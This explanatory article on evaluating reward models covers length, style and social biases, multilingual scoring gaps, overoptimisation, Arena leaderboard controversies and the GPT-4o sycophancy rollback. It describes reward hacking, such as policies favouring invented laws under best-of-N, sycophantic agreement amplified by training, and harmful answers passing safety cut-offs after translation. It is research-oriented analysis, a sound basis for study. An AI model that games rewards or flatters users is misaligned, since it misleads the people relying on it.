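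An overall average can hide a serious weakness, including social bias, so the developer should also look at the lowest scores in the areas that matter to its users. General benchmarks may not cover those areas. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of talking therapy. It has more than 13,000 prompts from 118 cases. Each case has six sessions, because a reply that sounds kind on its own may not fit what happened earlier. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs of answers and chose the intended one 86%, 92% and 94% of the time. However, the wrong answers came from language models that the researchers had instructed to make subtle mistakes, so they may be easier to spot than natural ones.

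A service that advises tenants could do something similar on a smaller scale by asking housing lawyers to compare pairs of its own model's answers. With 300 pairs, it could measure a reward model's accuracy to within about five percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a reward model that is close to guessing, but not to choose between two good ones.

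## Style, length and other features that sway the score

A reward model can choose the right answer in most test pairs by relying on a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies good answers without making them good. Length is the best-known example, and it misleads the reward model when someone makes an answer longer without making it better.

### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Suppose annotators compare answers to legal questions and always choose the one with sounder advice. Sound advice tends to take more words, so the chosen answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A small reward model is poor at assessing legal advice but can easily detect length. If it used length alone, it would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer answer log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points higher, because that gap gives the longer answer a predicted 80% chance of being chosen.

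Now suppose the model can also identify the sounder advice, but with only 70% accuracy. This signal adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points to the answer that looks sounder. If the two signals make independent errors, the model predicts best by adding them. When a short answer looks sounder than a long one, the long one still scores 0.54 points higher, and the model predicts a 63% chance that it will be chosen.

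For pairs like those in the training data, this prediction is correct. But padding the tenant's answer A with two paragraphs that repeat its content raises its score by 1.39 points, even though none of these annotators care about length. Even a model that recognised sounder advice 95% of the time would add 1.39 points for the padding, though length would rarely determine which answer scored higher.

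The Bradley–Terry loss can also make subtle differences harder to learn. The push on the two scores depends only on how surprising the annotator's choice was. But as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show, the resulting change to the network's weights also depends on how far apart the two answers' hidden states are. For the scoring head, the size of the change is

change = (1 − predicted chance of the chosen answer) × (distance between the hidden states)

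Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 33% chance of being preferred in each of two pairs. In one, a refusal and a full reply have hidden states 10 units apart. In the other, two solutions that differ by one wrong step have hidden states 1 unit apart. The model is equally wrong about both pairs, but the first changes the scoring head ten times as much (6.7 against 0.67). Xie and colleagues derive a similar limit for the rest of the network. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and produced the smallest changes.

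Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance and divides it by that pair's own distance, so close pairs count for more and distant pairs for less. The researchers tried it with two small language models and two preference datasets. In all four combinations, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1 to 2 percentage points and accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8. In one combination, accuracy on chat fell by about 2 points.

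The language models had only 2 and 3 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2, NormBT raised one reward model's score from 30% to 34%. That is still not far above guessing, so the benefit for strong reward models is uncertain. NormBT also relies on annotators having chosen carefully. If they picked at random between nearly identical answers, it would give those choices more weight too.

### Controlled pairs

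Some features earn higher reward because people want them. Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of votes, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't show whether voters liked the length itself or what the extra words said.

Researchers can use controlled pairs to test whether a reward model has learned a real human preference for a feature or exaggerates its value. They write two versions of an answer with the same content, changing only one feature, and compare people's choices with the reward model's scores. If people choose a version with bullet points 60% of the time and the scores also predict 60%, the model has learned a real preference. If people choose a padded version 40% of the time but the scores predict 80%, the model overvalues length.

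Many tests use a fixed standard instead of people's choices, such as the rule that padding should never make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used a correct answer to each school maths problem (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer over the incorrect one when the correct answer was short, but much better when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, so a correct answer was more likely to lose to a short incorrect one if it was padded. Their developers had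 curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models scored an answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." than when the same answer began with "The answer is...". When the correct answer included the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher when they were direct, which is harder to defend than preferring directness in correct answers. Human judgments may be one source of this bias, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked most errors in authoritative answers.

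The order in which two answers appear doesn't affect a reward model, but order within a single text can. When Fein and colleagues changed the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list, results varied by 2% to 28%.

They also tested whether reward models give higher scores to text that resembles a particular language model's writing. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers to users' prompts was under ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. An answer was typical of a language model if that model gave it a higher probability than the other nine generally did. The correlation between typicality and reward was weak. Ignoring its sign, it averaged about 0.1 for each reward model, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these figures suggests that typicality accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers on average,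 and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

This test did not use controlled pairs. Text typical of a better language model may also be better text, so some of the correlation could reflect quality. But any bias in it may help explain Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they started from.

### Correcting a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues found that they could reduce some of these biases without retraining. To correct for length, they ran the reward model on padded and concise versions of the same correct answers and averaged the final hidden states of each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents padding. They then removed that direction from every hidden state h before it reached the scoring head:

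corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction p. After the correction, changing the hidden state in that direction no longer affects the score.

The correction reduced the length bias and the penalty for uncertainty. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to maths problems. The average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but this did little to help the models recognise correct solutions, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

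The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the uncertainty correction did not change it. The formal test used to claim that accuracy held up was lenient, though, because it only ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, and 5 points is about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

The right strength for the correction varies between reward models. In another experiment, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They then measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The directions apparently also carried useful information in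 the second model.

The method did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing that bias also reduced agreement with users who were right. The researchers expect the same difficulty with sensitivity to models' styles, because style is hard to separate from what the text says.

### Social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including some language models trained with DPO that can also score answers. One test gave a short context and two possible continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a highly ranked reward model, looked almost perfectly neutral overall:

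| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure is close to 50% because the biases cancel out. The religion result is uncertain because there were few pairs, but the pattern for gender and profession was common. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the reverse of either. On race, seven models favoured the stereotype and seven favoured its opposite.

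A second test used pairs of sentences that differed only in a pronoun. The same Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the female version higher in 65%. A single test can miss a model's gender bias. A third model, ArmoRM, showed almost no preference on this test, but on the first test it had the strongest bias towards gender stereotypes of the five models that the researchers studied in detail.

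Among the 24 models with a RewardBench score, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on questions of safety, morals and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80) and better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation was −0.37 for gender stereotypes, which was not statistically significant, and −0.09 for the size of the pronoun bias. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same family of language model, so the choice of base model may matter more than the benchmark score.

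Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model worse at judging relevance. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, while the other four models studied in detail did so in 5% to 13%. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask explicitly for a continuation of the text, InternLM2's figure fell to about 13%. The tests used isolated sentences, so they don't show how much bias would reach users of a policy model trained with these rewards.

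### Language

Comparing translations can also show whether language affects scores when the content stays the same. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had four LLM judges and four reward models score RewardBench in 23 languages, using professional translations. The judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received some of the highest scores, and French, Italian and English some of the lowest. The reward models generally gave higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of web pages (rank correlation −0.81).

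Raw reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, so some variation between languages is expected. But the same languages repeatedly score highest with different evaluators, which suggests the differences aren't purely arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators gave higher scores in languages where they were less certain about the text. Uncertainty did not explain the whole effect, and within a single language, less predictable answers often scored lower.

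Accuracy tests miss this bias because both answers in a pair are in the same language, so their scores rise together. The bias matters when a developer uses one cut-off for every language, for example to filter out harmful answers. With the cut-off at the median score, the share of answers accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. On safety questions, one Skywork reward model chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Yet only 23% of the English answers passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer to a loaded question about free speech was rejected in English with a score of −4.51, but its Ukrainian translation passed with +3.57.

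Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced the acceptance gap by 60.9% on average. Some of the gap remained because languages differed in how widely their scores were spread and in which answers gained from translation. The adjustment also relies on language-identification software, which can fail on mixed text. When the researchers wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. Applying the lower English cut-off to these prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

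Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy model might learn to switch languages to get a higher reward. But they mostly translated the prompt and answer together, so their results don't show whether a Hindi answer to an English question would score higher than an English one.

### Comparing language models as if their style were equal

Arena can't rewrite every answer in the same style before people vote, so it adjusts for style statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the group that then ran Arena, adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

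P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure how the answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. The fit estimates how much each difference affects votes (γ) at the same time as the models' scores (r). Setting every z to zero then predicts the result if the two answers had the same style on these measures. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

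A 20-token difference therefore matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02). LMSYS then puts all four features on comparable scales.

The fit can separate a model's style from its strength because each model's answers vary in style. If two models meet many times and each tends to win when its answer is longer, the fit attributes those extra wins to length. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249 per unit on the adjusted scale, which is enough to turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. The effects of lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the fit had attributed some of the effect of length to lists, much as a reward model can give high scores to a feature that merely tends to accompany quality.

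These are some of the ranks on the August 2024 leaderboard, where models could share a place:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus started ten places behind GPT-4o-mini and finished one place ahead. In October 2026, Arena's text leaderboard showed style-adjusted scores by default.

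Leaderboards can adjust for other style features in the same way. Scale AI adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, and this moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Voters favoured answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. In April 2025, Arena tested an adjustment for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the adjustment lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference.

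Style control is less reliable than a controlled pair because it relies on ordinary votes. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning, which may be both longer and better. Similarly, an unnecessary refusal is usually short, but loses because it doesn't help. In both cases, people vote on the content, but style control may attribute their votes to length. The effects of style also vary by task. Arena found that they were different for search, and went back to unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

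Style control also faces an objection in principle, that clear formatting is part of what makes an answer useful. A tenant who must take four steps in order is better off with a numbered list than a dense paragraph, and knowing when to use a list is a skill. But style control subtracts just the average effect of a list, so a model that uses lists only where they help can keep the votes they bring beyond that average. Formatting is also much easier to change than substance, since a developer can tell a model to use numbered steps but can't teach it deposit law with an instruction.

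Which ranking is more useful therefore depends on who is choosing the model. A developer who will set the format and length of the answers should pay more attention to the adjusted ranking. The tenant will read whatever the model writes by default and may learn more from the unadjusted ranking, provided that the style people vote for also helps them act on the advice.

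## What happens when models are optimised for the score

A reward model can badly overrate one kind of answer and still look accurate, as long as the language model rarely writes that kind. Optimising for the score makes those answers common. In best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, a larger N makes it more likely that the reward model badly overrates an answer and picks it.

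### A worked example

Gans gives an example in which a language model has only three possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the prompt is the tenant's question, and the third answer quotes a law that doesn't exist:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague advice | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Advice quoting an invented law | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

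Quality here is the probability that the answer is acceptable. It makes up 60% of the reward, and the other 40% comes from a feature unrelated to quality, such as official-sounding language. The third answer has far more of this feature than the others.

An ordinary accuracy test would make this reward model look good. When the language model writes two different answers, the reward model picks the better one 92% of the time. It fails only when the invented law turns up, which is rare until someone starts drawing more answers:

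| Answers drawn (N) | Sound advice picked | Vague advice picked | Invented law picked | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The first few draws help because they nearly always include the sound answer, which scores higher than the vague one. After that, each extra draw mainly raises the chance that the invented law appears at least once. That chance is 1 − 0.98^N for N draws, and whenever the invented law appears, it gets the highest score. The average reward never falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would see no reason to stop adding draws.

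Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result is a model that gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Average quality is 0.86 when λ is 0.05 and 0.55 when λ is 0.005. As λ approaches zero, quality falls towards 0.4 because the model gives the third answer almost every time.

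But an imperfect reward model doesn't always make answers worse. Its errors do damage when they favour answers that optimisation can find. If the third answer's reward were 0.61 instead of 0.64, the sound answer would always win when it was available, and quality would keep rising towards 0.9 as the developer drew more answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which the reward is too high by the same amount for every answer and so picks the same answers as a perfect reward.

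Optimising a model's prompt can also exploit such errors, without changing the model. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a rewritten prompt raised a score for matching rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking their wording, but the model did not identify defects any more precisely.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models from the GPT-3 series. Having people judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used those labels to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy model against each smaller model and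 scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. To compare amounts of optimisation, the researchers used KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score's gain:

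best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation. In the best-of-N formula, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how strongly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, quality can decline very slowly as N increases. If quality peaked at about 150 answers, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues did not test values that high, but the curve they fitted to values of N up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

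Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher peaks, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, and the larger one gained less. The researchers had expected the larger one to overoptimise faster.

Quality would not fall if each score were simply the answer's true quality plus normally distributed noise unrelated to quality. If quality and noise varied equally, an answer that scored 2 points above average would, on average, be 1 point better than average. The score would exaggerate the improvement, but choosing a higher-scoring answer would still help. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise followed a different distribution or the reward models also made other kinds of error, like the one about the invented law.

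The gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show when people would have started to dislike the answers. But the pattern has reappeared with newer methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with rewards based on written rubrics and then tested on medical questions of a different kind from those in training. The stricter gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the score used in training kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

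### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution. For large datasets, the improvement over the starting model can't exceed roughly

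σ √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) limits the improvement. Further optimisation can help while K is below log(pM), but beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and further optimisation risks fitting the reward model's errors.

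Because of the logarithm, further improvement requires many more comparisons. Leaving p aside, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports about twice the divergence but only about 1.4 times the improvement.

To test the formula, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Arena. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. Each model's highest gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted the results much worse. For the smallest reward models, though, the researchers could not tell whether the scores followed the formula or grew in proportion to log M itself.

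Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or a full reinforcement learning run, and a developer doesn't know p. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about diminishing returns than as a way to calculate when to stop.

### When people approve of wrong answers

In these experiments the gold model is right by definition, but people make mistakes that a policy model can learn to exploit. In the 2024 reading test by Wen and colleagues, training raised people's approval of the model's answers but barely changed how often those answers were correct. The researchers found a similar effect with programming problems, whose answers a program can check.

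The researchers also measured how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct. They used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the trained model might have seemed more misleading just because it failed on different questions. People accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. Even a reward model that predicted people's verdicts perfectly would have rewarded the wrong answers they accepted.

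### Remedies

Developers can either limit how hard they optimise or try to improve the reward model. The usual limit is a penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given divergence, it produced a higher score from the reward model being optimised, but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

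Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop, which requires some judge other than the reward model. Divergence is also a crude measure of risk, because a policy model's choice of words can change a lot without harm, while a small, targeted change can greatly affect its behaviour.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs, and found that the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones similarly rose and then fell. Adding a correction for length did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The policy model can still exploit other shortcuts when a known one is blocked.

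An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of three reward models has a 10% chance of overrating the tenant's invented law. If their errors are independent, all three overrate it only 0.1% of the time, and in all other cases the lowest score is not inflated. But if the annotators who supplied the training data liked official-sounding language, all three models will probably make the same mistake. This is consistent with a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for exploiting a reward's errors.

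Fresh labels deal with errors that were too rare to matter in the original data. In the three-answer example, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs compare the answer with the invented law to one of the others. After best-of-64, that answer makes up 73% of the chosen answers, so annotators who judge the new answers will see it often and can mark it down. Anthropic similarly collected comparisons from RLHF-trained models that it replaced about once a week. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report that repeated rounds of feedback slow overoptimisation but bring smaller gains each time. They also warn that the reward model and the policy model can end up with the same blind spots.

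New labels don't help if the annotators also believe the invented law is real. To recognise that it is invented, annotators need time, expertise or a way to check the answer.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the policy model's hidden states. It describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In a small sample, the hidden states for overoptimised answers differed clearly from those for normal ones, so they may offer an early warning. A developer would still need to check whether the flagged answers were worse.

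### Choosing the best of many models

A company that tests several versions of a model on Arena and releases the one with the highest score is also using best-of-N, but choosing among models instead of answers. The winner may be better than the other versions, or just lucky. If all the versions are equally good, the top score will be too high by an average of about 1.5 standard errors with 10 versions and about 2.0 with 27.

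If each version gets 3,000 votes, 35% of them ties, the standard error of its score is about 5 points. Luck alone would then raise the highest score among 27 versions by about 10 points. That is a small lead, but neighbouring models in Arena's top ten were at most eight points apart in November 2026.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of letting a few large companies do this. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. The team analysed 2 million battles involving 243 models, and also collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Arena published scores only for the models that companies released.

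The researchers identified each private model's maker by asking the model, a method that can give wrong answers. They also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained from testing so many variants. The Logic reports that Cohere's research lab corrected its figures for Google after publication.

They therefore ran their own test, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The gap between the identical copies is well within the range of chance. The larger gap probably also reflects some real difference, at least in how much Arena's visitors liked the answers.

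In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which surprised users because it seemed worse to them than models ranked below it. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public. In response, Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the public version to the site, according to a statement quoted by Willison.

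### Data from Arena

Companies also receive data from Arena, because visitors' prompts are sent to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) combined. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Companies also receive more prompts when they test more variants. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

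Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To test how much Arena data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

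| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But the flat MMLU score doesn't show that the improvement was worthless, because a model can get better at answering the kinds of questions people ask without learning more facts.

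The researchers also objected to how Arena retired models. It had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired, and it retired open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones. This can distort the ranking if the prompts change later. For example, a retired model that is good at Russian can't benefit when more visitors write in Russian. In a simulation with four models, retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order.

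### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the recommendations but disputed most of the charges:

| Charge | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let favoured companies test many private variants | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed; Cohere itself had tested nine models in 2025 |
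| Testing several variants can add 100 points or more | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
| Identical models can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Open models make up only 8.8% | The figure leaves out open-weight models such as Llama; the full share is 40.9% |
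| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used Arena-Hard and an LLM judge, not votes on Arena |

Arena appears to be right about how much luck can raise a score. If 35% of votes are ties, the best of 50 equally good models would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each, which matches Arena's figure. Singh and colleagues' estimates are hard to reconcile, since their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants and their main text gives about 50 points for 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that their simulation confused finding a better variant with getting a lucky score. The simulated gain depends heavily on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

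The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. The two sides agree on why identical copies of a model scored differently. Both scores were within the expected noise, and a company that can keep the higher one benefits from that noise.

Other points remain in dispute. Arena says every company could test several variants, but it did not promise to state this explicitly until after the criticism, and Singh and colleagues found no academic lab testing privately. Arena is right that the 112% gain was measured on Arena-Hard, not in votes. Singh and colleagues reply that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. This shows that the two tests rank existing models similarly, but a model trained on Arena data could still improve more on one than on the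 other. A test with real votes would be needed to settle how much the data helps.

### What Arena changed

Arena first promised to label scores as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes, but only when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. By September 2025, it applied a similar label to any model with votes from before its release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models, but still gave high-scoring models more battles. By April 2026, Arena typically gave public models an equal chance of being chosen for battles, with exceptions such as extra battles for new and leading models.

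Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also covers models that join the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version is different. Arena has not adopted the recommendations to publish every private variant's score and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Companies can still test several variants privately, withdraw them and receive conversation data from the tests.

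New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its rating by 10 points, another 9,000 accurate votes reduce the error to about 2.5 points. But new votes don't address Willison's main objection, that private testing encourages companies to build models for the leaderboard and hides how many attempts they needed. Arena replies that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

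Whether it helps depends on how well Arena's votes track usefulness among the variants a company tests. Suppose a company picks the best of 27 variants, with enough votes to rule out luck. Its choice will on average be about one standard deviation more useful than a typical variant if the correlation between votes and usefulness is 0.5, but no more useful if the correlation is zero, however many people vote. The customised Maverick reached second place with real votes, and more votes from the same kind of visitor might only have confirmed its rank.

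## Approval and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. People who tried the update before its release had liked it, but it was sycophantic, which means that it agreed with or praised users when the situation called for correction or qualification. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

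### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with more recent training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

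OpenAI's checks before release mostly came out well, including its automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

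The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people give a thumbs-up to an answer that wrongly agrees with them, training rewards the answer and the test counts it as an improvement.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems of personality, reliability or deception even when the A/B tests look good. In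 an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But its account fits a mathematical result about how training affects agreement.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

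Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. For each possible answer, let A be 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the answer's reward. As in the example of the invented law, training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results, where β = 1/λ is the strength of optimisation. The probability of agreement then changes by

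change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and Cov is the covariance between agreement and exp(βr) over the same answers. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(βr). When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones.

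Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a landlord may never deduct anything from a deposit. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the tenant 70% of the time. The reward is 0.5 for agreement and 0 for correction, and β is 2. Training multiplies the probability of agreement by exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, and leaves the probability of correction unchanged. This gives 0.82 for agreement and 0.70 for correction. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the model agrees 54% of the time.

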